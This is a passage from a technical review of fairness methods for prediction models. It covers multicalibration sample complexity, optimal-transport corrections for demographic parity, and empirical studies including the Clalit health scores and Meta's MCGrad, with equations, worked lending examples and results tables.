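which is a group's expected calibration error multiplied by its share of the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results to this measure. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the first algorithm needed about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ cases. From 2022, algorithms with randomized scores needed about $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The paper proves that about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases are enough and that no algorithm can do better in general. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, these rates give 1.28 billion, 160,000 and 8,000 cases.

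Ordinary calibration takes only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, or 400 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$, because a model can give everyone the estimated base rate. The number of cases grows in the same way for any fixed number of groups, since a corrector can estimate the rate in every combination of groups directly. It grows faster, as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, once the number of groups also increases, even slowly, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the paper's hardest case, there are about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds of people, and a fairly small collection of groups forces the model to learn each kind's rate to within about $\varepsilon$. Each rate takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, which gives $\varepsilon^{-3}$ in total, though real populations may well need fewer.

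Even so, 8,000 cases give small groups little protection. Because the measure multiplies each group's error by its size, an overall error of 0.05 allows an average miscalibration of 0.5 in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Reducing that group's own error to 0.05 requires $\varepsilon=0.005$, which takes 8 million cases at the same rate. Guarantees that build on multicalibration can require even more. Globus-Harris and colleagues' bound for fair thresholds, for example, adds about $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to the error rate, so keeping this addition below 4 percentage points takes $\varepsilon=0.0001$, or about a trillion cases.

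### The same score for the same person

The algorithms that first reached $\varepsilon^{-3}$ draw each score at random from a distribution that depends on the person's features. Two patients with identical features can therefore receive different scores, as can one patient scored twice. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, point out that this randomness fits poorly with multicalibration as a standard of trustworthiness and makes a model harder to audit.

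Randomness can satisfy calibration without giving anyone a useful score. In one example, half of all patients are of a kind that never has the outcome, and the other half are of a kind that always does. The model scores each patient at random, giving the first kind 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3, and reversing these probabilities for the second kind. A third of the patients scored 1/3 have the outcome, as do two-thirds of those scored 2/3, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But if the hospital draws one score for each kind and gives it to every patient of that kind, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

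Flipping coins in advance works if every combination of features is rare, because the errors average out. For very common combinations, the corrector can estimate the rate directly. Combinations between these extremes are harder, and earlier deterministic methods needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ cases, or 64 million at $\varepsilon=0.05$. Noarov and Roth use some of the data to build a confidence interval for each combination, which is narrow for common ones and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. They then train a randomized model whose scores must stay close to the interval. The more common a combination is, the less its score can vary, so fixing the coin flips afterwards adds little error. The resulting deterministic score needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, which is the optimal rate.

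The same technique gives deterministic omnipredictors from about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the losses and rules. A hospital that only wants good decisions under many different losses therefore needs much less data than full multicalibration requires.

### A cheaper guarantee, and a more expensive one

Calibrated multiaccuracy is stronger than multiaccuracy but weaker than multicalibration. It requires scores to be calibrated overall and right on average in every group, but within a group, high scores may still be too high and low scores too low. With suitably chosen tests, it is enough for omniprediction. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (November 2026), Lu, Noarov and Roth gave the first proof that it takes less data than multicalibration. They also proved that it takes more data when scores must be deterministic than when they can be randomized,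 which is not the case for multicalibration.

| Guarantee | Scores | Rate | Cases at $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Deterministic | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 400 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Randomized | $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ | 1,800 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Deterministic | $\varepsilon^{-8/3}$ | 2,900 |
| Multicalibration | Either | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8,000 |

The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and the number of groups, though having more groups also raises the deterministic rate for calibrated multiaccuracy. The method that achieves that rate can take exponential time, so for now it shows that the rate is statistically possible but is not a practical tool.

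Multicalibration takes more data when a model predicts more than a probability. A hospital planning its beds may want each patient's expected length of stay, the variation around it, and the chance of a very long stay. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that a model can't always be multicalibrated for variance alone. Suppose half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance is zero within each half but 1/4 across all patients, so no variance prediction is right for both halves and for everyone together. Predicting the mean as well separates the two halves. For $k$ linked quantities, with $k$ at least 2, the number of cases needed grows as about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$. Predicting mean, variance and skewness together would take about 3.2 million cases at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

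### Collections too large to list

The algorithms with the best rates go through every group in the collection, which is impossible for collections such as all small decision trees over a patient's features. In October 2026, Okoroafor gave an algorithm that needs only a search routine that takes weighted cases and returns the group that fits them best. It uses about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ (the VC dimension) is the largest number of people whom the groups can split in every possible way. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least $1/\varepsilon^7$ cases. If the features can be put in some order, as they can on any computer, the scores can be deterministic.

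Avoiding the list requires more cases. With $d=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the new algorithm's rate gives 160,000 cases, against 16,000 for one that can go through all the groups. Okoroafor proved that, once $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, no algorithm restricted to a reasonable number of searches can avoid this increase.

Checking someone else's model can be harder than building a multicalibrated one. Okoroafor showed that for some collections of groups, approximating a given model's multicalibration error is NP-hard even though the search routine is fast and the learning algorithm therefore works. A regulator or hospital can instead measure swap multicalibration error, a stricter measure that is calculated using the worst group for each score separately. The search routine makes this error easy to compute, with about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases for a model that uses about $1/\varepsilon$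 different scores. A low swap error guarantees a low ordinary error, but a model with a high swap error can still be well multicalibrated.

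## Optimal transport: moving every group to one score distribution, 2020 to 2023

Demographic parity holds at every cutoff only if scores have the same distribution in every group. Many distributions meet this condition, including one that gives everyone the same score. Around 2020, researchers began to treat the choice as an optimization problem of finding the common distribution that all groups can reach with the smallest total change. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, and Le Gouic and colleagues independently solved it for mean squared error.

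### Moving scores at the lowest cost

Both teams used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of material into a new shape as cheaply as possible, which Monge first studied in 1781. Here the material is people, and their positions are their scores. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other. It has several versions, including

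$$W_1=\min E|S'-S|,\qquad W_2^2=\min E(S'-S)^2,$$

where the minimum is over all ways of giving the new scores the required distribution.

The cheapest plan keeps people in order. Suppose two people have scores $x_1<x_2$ and must receive the new scores $y_1<y_2$. Giving the higher new score to the person with the lower old one would raise the total squared change by $2(x_2-x_1)(y_2-y_1)$, which is positive. So someone at the 30th percentile of the old distribution should go to the 30th percentile of the new one. Let $Q_g(u)$ be the score at rank $u$ in group $g$, with ranks running from 0 to 1, and let $Q(u)$ be the score at that rank in the new distribution. Then

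$$W_2^2=\int_0^1\big(Q_g(u)-Q(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

### Averaging the groups at each rank

The corrector still has to choose the new distribution. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, the total squared change is the sum of these distances, each multiplied by $w_g$. The corrector can minimize it separately at each rank, where the best new score is the weighted average of the groups' old scores. Mathematicians call the resulting distribution the Wasserstein barycenter, after the center of gravity of several weights. For someone in group $g$ with score $s$, the correction is

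$$S'=\sum_h w_h\,Q_h\big(F_g(s)\big),$$

where $F_g(s)$ is the share of the group scoring at or below $s$. The corrector finds the person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores. The US Employment Service's conversion of 1981 stopped after the first step and reported the rank itself.

If the old score is the best possible predictor, the rise in mean squared error equals the mean squared change (the second identity in the first section), so no other score that satisfies parity is more accurate. If the old score is calibrated within groups, the same is true among scores that use only the old score and the group.

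In the two-group lending example, the bottom 50% of each group score 0.2 and the top 30% score 0.8. Between those ranks, people in A score 0.8 and people in B score 0.2, so both get the average, 0.5. This lowers the scores of twenty people in A and raises the scores of twenty in B. These forty people are a fifth of all applicants, and moving each score by 0.3 raises mean squared error by $0.2\times0.3^2=0.018$, from 0.160 to 0.178. The crude method from the first section, which raised twenty people in B from 0.2 to 0.8, adds twice as much error across the two groups.

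All 50 high scorers in A have the same score, so the tie has to be broken. Chzhen and colleagues do this by adding a tiny random number to every score, for instance one no larger than 0.00001. In this example, 20 of the 50, chosen at random, then lose 0.3. This noise matters much less when scores are finely spread, and two members of the same group can then swap order only if their original scores were close enough for the noise to reverse them.

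Fitting the correction requires people's scores and groups but not their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the correction brings groups close to parity whatever the original model. For any two groups, the largest gap in approval rates across all cutoffs is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$ in expectation, where $N$ is the number of people sampled from the smaller group. With 10,000 people from that group, the bound is 6 percentage points.

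### What happens to calibration

Among people now scored 0.5, 80% repay in A and 20% in B, so the scores are no longer calibrated within groups. They are still calibrated overall, since 20 of those 40 people repay. Overall calibration holds whenever the old scores were calibrated within groups and the weights are population shares, because each new score is then the average true rate of everyone at that rank. That average is the best forecast available to someone who knows an applicant's rank within their group but not the group itself. A lender who knows the group has a strong reason to treat a 0.5 in A differently from a 0.5 in B.

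Full parity always conflicts with calibration within groups when base rates differ (see the section on COMPAS). *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) adds that when average outcomes differ greatly between groups, any score that satisfies parity must have a large error on at least one group. In the example, a common average score must be at least 6 percentage points off for A or B. The barycenter's average, 0.44, is 6 points too low for A and 6 points too high for B.

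The new scores also change decisions. A lender that approves only applicants who score above 0.5 now approves 30% of each group. That means fewer loans for group A and no more for group B, and A's true positive rate drops from 80% to 48%, below B's 63%. If the lender also approves applicants who score exactly 0.5, it approves 50% of each group. Accuracy is 74% in both cases.

The weights determine which group moves further. Suppose A made up 80% of applicants. Weighting by population share would give a middle score of 0.68, so the affected people in A would lose 0.12 and those in B would gain 0.48. Equal weights would bring both to 0.5, and weights inversely proportional to group size would bring both to 0.32. In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) leave this choice to people who know the application. Weighting by population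 share keeps the overall average unchanged, so a company that set salaries this way would not need a larger budget.

### Results on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the correction on models that predict quantities. This table gives their results for random forests. The gap is the largest difference between groups in the share of people whose predictions fall below any one value.

| Prediction (groups) | Mean squared error, before and after | Gap, before and after |
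|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities (race) | 0.020, 0.033 | 45%, 8% |
| Law students' grades (race) | 0.046, 0.064 | 11%, 2% |
| Grades in a US youth survey (race) | 0.055, 0.070 | 55%, 3% |
| Portuguese pupils' grades (gender) | 3.59, 4.18 | 45%, 2% |
| University students' grades (gender) | 1.31, 1.49 | 10%, 1% |

The size of the original gap was a poor predictor of how much the correction raised error. Removing most of an 11-point gap raised the law school model's error by 39%, while removing a 45-point gap raised the Portuguese model's by 16%. One reason may be that the gap depends on how many people fall on each side of a cutoff, not on how far their predictions have to move. The correction had about 12% more error on average and about 53% smaller gaps than a constrained training method by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, so the experiments do not show which method is more accurate at the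 same level of parity.

*Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) applies the method to insurance, where a premium can depend on the whole range of predictions, not just one cutoff. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adapts the method by computing a separate barycenter at each value of another variable, so it compares groups only among people who share that value.

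### Changing the fewest decisions

In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) had already looked for the correction that reaches parity at every cutoff while changing the fewest decisions. They assumed the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If someone's score moves from 0.8 to 0.5, the decision changes only if the cutoff lies between the two, and the chance of that is 30%. The expected share of changed decisions is therefore the mean absolute change in scores, so the corrector should minimize $W_1$ instead of $W_2^2$.

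At each rank, the best new score is now the weighted median of the groups' scores. With two groups of unequal size, the median is the larger group's score, so only the smaller group's scores change. If A made up 80% of applicants, its scores would stay the same and those of the affected people in B would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. When the groups are equally large, as in the original example, every middle score from 0.2 to 0.8 gives the same mean absolute change, 0.06.

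The researchers corrected logistic regression models on four datasets. They measured disparity by averaging the gap in approval rates between two groups over all cutoffs, then adding up these averages for every pair of groups. For comparison, they shifted each group's scores to equalize approval rates only at a cutoff of 0.5.

| Dataset | Error at cutoff 0.5, before and after transport | Disparity, original | Disparity, shifted scores | Disparity, transport |
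|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 14.2%, 17.4% | 0.81 | 1.06 | 0.04 |
| Bank Marketing | 9.4%, 10.0% | 0.61 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| German Credit | 24.8%, 25.8% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Communities & Crime | 11.6%, 32.1% | 7.65 | 2.68 | 0.68 |

Aiming for parity at one cutoff worsened disparity across all cutoffs on the first two datasets. On the crime data, transport nearly tripled the error rate, leaving the corrected model no more accurate than one that never predicted high crime. Such a model would be wrong about 30% of the time, because a community counted as high-crime only if its crime rate was above the 70th percentile.

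### Going part of the way

A corrector may want less disparity without paying for full parity. Chzhen and Schreuder worked out the best way to do this for squared error. They measure disparity by $U$, the weighted sum of the groups' squared distances from their barycenter. If the old score is the best possible, $U$ is also the price of full parity, 0.018 in the lending example. To reduce $U$ to a fraction $\alpha$ of its original value, the corrector mixes the old score with the fully corrected one:

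$$S_\alpha=\sqrt{\alpha}\,S+(1-\sqrt{\alpha})\,S'.$$

Each group's distance from the barycenter shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt\alpha$, so the squared distance falls to $\alpha U$. Each person's score moves a fraction $1-\sqrt\alpha$ of the full distance, so the added error is $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2U$.

No other correction can achieve this with a smaller mean squared change. Suppose a correction has a mean squared change of $R$ and leaves disparity at or below $\alpha U$. Moving the corrected groups to their new barycenter then requires a further root mean square change of at most $\sqrt{\alpha U}$. The two moves together bring all groups to one distribution, which requires a root mean square change of at least $\sqrt U$ from the original scores. So $\sqrt R+\sqrt{\alpha U}\ge\sqrt U$, and $R$ is at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2U$.

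Halving the squared disparity raises mean squared error by $(1-\sqrt{1/2})^2$, or about 9%, of the increase from removing the disparity entirely. In the example, the scores of twenty people in A move to 0.71 and those of twenty people in B to 0.29, and mean squared error rises by only 0.0015.

The benefit is smaller than it sounds because the disparity is squared. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 0.12 to 0.085, a reduction of 29%. Halving that gap would take a quarter of the full increase in error, 0.0045. At a cutoff of 0.5, approval rates would still be 50% and 30%, because nobody in this example reaches the cutoff until the correction is complete. With finely spread scores, a partial correction would change some decisions.

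A correction fitted to a small sample also needs a safety margin. Chzhen and Schreuder simulated a linear model with 500 cases in five groups. When they set the target at exactly the desired disparity, the actual disparity exceeded it in almost half of the runs. A lower target kept disparity down but made the predictions consistently less accurate.

### The exact cost in accuracy

Mean squared error matters to someone who uses the scores themselves, but a lender making yes-or-no decisions may care more about how many of those decisions are wrong. In *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) derived the lowest error rate possible under demographic parity for any number of groups and outcomes. Earlier results covered only special cases, such as two groups or perfectly predictable outcomes.

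For a yes-or-no outcome, approving someone with true probability $p$ is wrong with probability $1-p$, and refusing them is wrong with probability $p$. The chance of error is therefore the distance from $p$ to the decision, counted as 1 or 0. The lowest error rate under parity is

$$\min_q\sum_g w_g\,W_1(P_g,q),$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of true probabilities in group $g$, and $q$ must put everyone at 0 or 1. The cheapest plan approves the highest-scoring people in each group, so the lender only has to choose a common approval rate.

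In the lending example, approving both groups at the same rate, anywhere from 30% to 50%, raises the error rate from 20% to 26%, because lowering A's approval rate by a point adds as many errors as raising B's by a point. If A made up 80% of applicants, leaving A's approval rate unchanged and approving 50% of B would add the fewest errors, reducing overall accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

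If outcomes are perfectly predictable, parity is possible without losing accuracy exactly when base rates are equal. Xian and colleagues show that equal base rates are not enough when prediction is imperfect. Suppose half of group C score 0.8 and half 0.2, while three quarters of group D score 0.6 and the rest 0.2. Both base rates are 50%, but a cutoff of 0.5 approves 50% of C and 75% of D. Refusing a third of the people in D who scored 0.6 equalizes these rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, which is 2.5 percentage points if the groups are equally large.

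The method still produces parity when applied to real, imperfect scores. Its error rate exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most twice the average distance between the score and the true probability, so an average distance of 0.05 could add up to 10 percentage points to the error rate. If the score is calibrated within groups, no fair rule that uses only the score and group is more accurate than the one this method produces. With enough labelled cases, it is therefore better to calibrate first and then impose parity.

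For more than two outcomes, a linear program chooses what share of people receive each prediction, keeping that share the same in every group, and assigns people to predictions accordingly. On four datasets, Xian and colleagues found that this method reached smaller gaps and better trade-offs with accuracy than the projection method of Alghamdi and colleagues, most clearly when predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Some disparity remained, especially in a task with five racial categories and five income brackets. Xian and colleagues suspect that small groups had too few cases, since the guaranteed limit on the extra gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a group's sample size.

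### When the choice of distance matters

Alghamdi and colleagues look for the nearest fair model under the Kullback-Leibler divergence or a related measure. A simple case shows how this differs from squared distance. Suppose parity requires only that groups have the same average score, and the corrector minimizes the divergence formula from the first section. Its derivative with respect to $S'$ is the difference between the new and old logits. At the minimum, this difference must be the same for everyone in a group:

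$$\ln\frac{S'}{1-S'}=\ln\frac{S}{1-S}+\lambda_g.$$

The correction multiplies the odds of everyone in group $g$ by $e^{\lambda_g}$. With squared distance, it would instead add the same amount to every score in the group, unless that took some below 0 or above 1. The table shows what each choice does in the lending example.

| Requirement | Change minimized | Best correction | Added squared error |
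|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Mean squared | 20 people in each group move to 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Same distribution | Mean absolute | The same people move to any common score from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.018 to 0.036 |
| Same average | Mean squared | A's scores fall by 0.06 and B's rise by 0.06 | 0.0036 |
| Same average | Kullback-Leibler | Divide A's odds by 1.44 and multiply B's by 1.44 | 0.0036 |

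The last two corrections are almost identical here because every score is moderate. They would differ for an applicant in A with a score of 0.99, which would drop to 0.93 under squared distance but only to 0.986 under Kullback-Leibler divergence. Kullback-Leibler projection therefore suits uses where near-certain predictions are especially important, such as ruling out a disease.

Equal average scores lead to equal approval rates if the lender approves each person with a probability equal to their score, but with a cutoff of 0.5, neither correction changes any decision. Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Fairness-Aware Post-Processing in Supervised Classification* that their first method has this drawback. It limits the covariance between score and group while minimizing a mix of absolute and squared changes. Their second method swaps decisions directly,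 choosing the swaps with the smallest penalty until approval rates are close enough. It gave the best balance between parity and accuracy on the five datasets they tried.

### A tree around the model

Transport moves everyone at the same rank in a group by the same amount, even if the model is wrong about only some of them. Soen, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, in *Fair Wrapping for Black-box Predictions*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, use people's features to apply different corrections. Their wrapper is a decision tree that sorts people by yes-or-no questions and assigns a number $a$ to each final branch. The new score is

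$$S'=\frac{S^{a}}{S^{a}+(1-S)^{a}},$$

which multiplies the logit by $a$. This is temperature scaling with a separate temperature of $1/a$ on each branch, except that $a$ can also be negative, which moves scores to the other side of 0.5.

The tree usually splits by group first, so that correcting one group does not affect another. It then repeatedly splits the branch with the most people, using the question that best separates cases where the model's confidence is justified from those where it is not. In a toy hiring example, every applicant had a 70% chance of being hired, but the model's scores depended on age and on an irrelevant feature. The wrapper cut log loss in the worst-predicted age group from 1.09 to 0.62, close to the minimum of 0.61.

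Soen and colleagues also limit how far the new scores can be from the old. If the old scores are between about 0.05 and 0.95 and every $a$ is between 2/3 and 4/3, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is at most 0.075 for any population. An auditor can read the tree to see who receives which correction, and can undo the corrections by applying $1/a$ on each branch.

But within those limits, the wrapper, like ordinary temperature scaling, changes no decision at a cutoff of 0.5. Equalizing approval rates at that cutoff would require $a$ to be zero or negative in some branches, and the guarantee of a small change would then no longer apply.

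## Multicalibration on real data, 2021 to 2026

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) tested multicalibration on two risk scores that doctors already used. The Pooled Cohort Equations estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease, and FRAX estimates the risk of a fracture from osteoporosis. The researchers applied the Pooled Cohort Equations to 1,021,041 patients and FRAX to 1,116,324, all from Clalit, an Israeli health fund. They defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, then corrected the scores with an adapted version of the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues.

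The main measure was the ratio of observed to predicted odds in each subgroup, which is 1 if predictions are right on average. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. In preliminary results from 2019, the ratio for the cardiovascular score was above 1.49 in a fifth of subgroups and below 0.81 in another fifth. For people with a predicted risk of 5%, those ratios mean actual risks of 7.3% and 4.1%. After the correction, the middle three fifths of subgroups had ratios between 0.97 and 1.07. In the published study, the variance of the ratio across subgroups fell by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for FRAX.

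In the preliminary results, overall accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose by 0.12% for the cardiovascular score and 0.31% for FRAX. This area is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it.

The study tested the correction under favorable conditions. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, note that every subgroup had at least 5,000 patients, and that the team fitted the correction on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. All the patients came from the same health fund, so the study could not show whether the correction would work elsewhere. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, later tested multiaccuracy, the weaker correction, on populations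 that differed from the original in place and time or through migration. It still reduced the average error in subgroup calibration by 71.8%.

Gains were more modest in smaller samples. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) corrected models that predict which emergency patients will be admitted to two Boston hospitals. They measured the average calibration error across groups that combine race or ethnicity with gender.

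| | Visits | Uncorrected | Corrected for each attribute | Corrected for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 160,016 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 22,222 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

The area under the ROC curve stayed within 0.01 of its original value, but calibration errors on new patients were still six to eight times the tolerance of 0.01 that the researchers had set for the algorithm. Some of that error is probably noise, because the children's hospital recorded only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, and a group that small will show a calibration error even if its scores are correct.

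### Forty-five thousand runs

Hansen and colleagues asked how often a model needs this correction. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, and measured the smoothed calibration error of the group where it was highest. In the text datasets, each group consisted of the comments or reviews containing a certain word. A toxicity filter that underestimates the toxicity of posts mentioning Muslims, for example, would leave more abuse of Muslims online.

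The experiments tested the algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, which treats multicalibration as a game between two learning algorithms. This table gives the worst-group error on MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, with the settings that did best on validation data.

| Model | Uncorrected | Hébert-Johnson | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
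|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither algorithm significantly improved the three models that were already well calibrated. The other three improved a lot, but every model had the same error after correction with the Hébert-Johnson algorithm. Accuracy was also identical, at 83.5%, barely more than the 83% from predicting that nobody has the outcome. This is probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and none for the model. If so, the algorithm replaced naive Bayes with a cruder model on this dataset rather than repairing it.

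On three of the other four tabular datasets, well-calibrated models gained at most 0.01. On the fourth, a set of mortgage applications called HMDA, neural networks, random forests and logistic regression all gained 0.03 to 0.07, so Hansen and colleagues' summary that simple neural networks gain nothing on tabular data is slightly too strong. They suspect that HMDA is a harder prediction task, which left the uncorrected models worse calibrated.

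Larger models for images and text benefited more. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a vision model that detects cancer in tissue slides, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a network that classifies Amazon reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, though accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 84.8%.

Ordinary calibration maps were often good enough. Isotonic regression achieved most of the available improvement for naive Bayes in the table, and it reduced worst-group error in four of the six image and text experiments. For DistilBERT, a small language model trained to detect toxic comments, it cut that error from 0.060 to 0.032, while multicalibration cut it only to 0.043. Ordinary calibration can work this well when a model is similarly overconfident for every group, but not when its predictions are too high for some groups and too low for others,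 as in the cardiovascular study.

Isotonic regression also has no settings to tune. Getting the best results from the game-based algorithms across 30 tabular experiments required at least 15 different configurations, and many configurations did not improve the model. Trying every configuration on 100,000 cases took one to two hours.

### The cost of holding data back

Training a model and then correcting it requires dividing the labelled cases between the two steps. On HMDA, Hansen and colleagues' neural network had the lowest worst-group calibration error when they kept 40% of the cases for the correction, but the highest accuracy when they kept only 10%. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower with the 40% split.

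Using the same cases to train and correct a model avoids this choice but often fails. A neural network may fit its training data so closely that its scores on that data look calibrated in every group, which leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. For most models on HMDA, reusing the training data worked about as well as holding data back. On a dataset of credit card defaults, reuse raised the worst-group error of many corrected models by 0.05 to 0.1.

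A bank or college that corrects a vendor's model does not face this trade-off. The vendor trained the model on other data, so the institution can use all of its own records to fit and test the correction. Clalit was in a similar position with the two medical scores. The negative results on tabular data therefore apply mainly to institutions that build their own models.

### MCGrad

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction method that engineers at Meta designed so that people could use it without listing groups or tuning settings. Users specify only the relevant features, such as age and country, and the method uses gradient-boosted trees to search for groups where the model's predictions are miscalibrated.

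1. Split the labelled cases into a training part and a validation part, and convert each score to a logit.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outcomes, using each person's features and current score as inputs. Add the trees' output to the logit.
3. Multiply all the logits by the constant that minimizes log loss. Boosting takes deliberately small steps, and this makes up for the shortfall.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until log loss on the validation part stops falling.
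5. Fit the same number of rounds again on all the labelled cases.

If $F_t$ is the logit after round $t$, $S_t$ the score, $h_t$ the trees' output and $\theta_t$ the constant, each round computes

$$F_t(x)=\theta_t\big(F_{t-1}(x)+h_t(x,S_{t-1}(x))\big).$$

Including the old score as an input makes this more than ordinary boosting. When the trees have minimized log loss, every tree $h$ they could have used satisfies, approximately,

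$$E\big[h(X,S_{t-1})\,(Y-S_t)\big]=0.$$

One branch of a tree might contain women over 60 whose old score was between 0.3 and 0.4, and the equation makes their new scores right on average. But multicalibration groups people by their new scores. The two groupings match only when another round would change nothing, so the method needs several rounds. It ran for 20 to 35 rounds on four large census datasets. Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on 6 of the 11 datasets tested.

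MCGrad has two main safeguards against harming accuracy. It returns the original scores if even the first round raises log loss on the validation cases. It also sets a minimum branch size, because a branch of people with very low scores may contain nobody with the outcome purely by chance, and the trees would then push those scores towards 0. The sum of $S(1-S)$ in a branch must be at least 20, which takes about 2,000 people at a score of 0.01. At moderate scores, another rule sets the minimum at 160 people.

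### Benchmarks and production results

Tax and colleagues first corrected logistic regression models on 11 public datasets. They measured multicalibration error by dividing each group's calibration error by the amount expected from chance and taking the highest value across groups. The table gives the average reduction, first for a very large collection of groups and then for the short lists that Hansen and colleagues used.

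| Correction | Large collection | Short lists |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| One round of boosting with two-level trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The other methods that correct for groups received the short lists as input, while MCGrad received only the underlying features. MCGrad also lowered log loss by an average of 10.4% and never increased it. Tax and colleagues say these results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy.

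The results conflict less than they seem to. In a group of 100,000 people with scores near 0.5, chance produces an average error of about 0.0016. Removing a calibration gap of 0.01, more than six times that level, therefore counts as a large improvement on Meta's measure but as only 0.01 on Hansen and colleagues'. The gains also differed greatly between datasets. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on 3.2 million census records, but by only 4% on 30,000 credit card records and 2.8% on MEPS. Part of the gain in log loss may also come from adding a better model, since boosted trees can capture patterns that the initial logistic regression misses. A comparison with boosted trees trained from scratch would have shown how much, but the benchmarks did not include one.

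Meta's production tests partly answer that objection. On one platform, Meta compared 27 models that already used boosted trees and Platt scaling against MCGrad versions on live traffic. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta switched to it. It also ranked cases better, which Platt scaling cannot do, so the correction must have learned something from the features that the original models had missed.

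The researchers evaluated models with and without MCGrad on a second platform in two periods. Negative changes in log loss and calibration error are improvements.

| | Median change | A tenth of models did worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, 120 models | −1.39% | +0.02% |
| Calibration error, 120 models | −53.8% | +7.6% |
| Log loss, 65 models | −0.86% | +1.75% |
| Calibration error, 65 models | −58.2% | +26.2% |

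The safeguards did not always work. When the researchers examined a sample of the failures, they mostly found mistakes by the models' owners, such as using training and test data from different populations. Early stopping cannot detect this mismatch, because the validation cases come from the same population as the training cases. A bank could have the same problem without making a mistake if its applicants change after it fits a correction.

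With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm. MCGrad handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and the researchers did not test it on images or text.

### What the trees must be able to express

MCGrad came with only limited theory. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, September 2026) gave the first general analysis of corrections that use the old score as a feature. Its version minimizes squared error and stops when no available update reduces the error by more than a set amount. Its guarantees depend on which updates are available. Let $u$ be the current score, $b(x)$ a test for some group or pattern, and $\eta$ the step size.

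| Available updates | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| $u+\eta\,b(x)$ | Multiaccuracy |
| The same, but only for scores in a chosen interval | Multicalibration |
| The same, but only for chosen intervals of both $u$ and $b(x)$ | A stricter form, which also holds at each level of $b(x)$ |

With boosted trees, this means a single tree must be able to split on both the score and the features. Trees with only one split each cannot single out older women with low scores.

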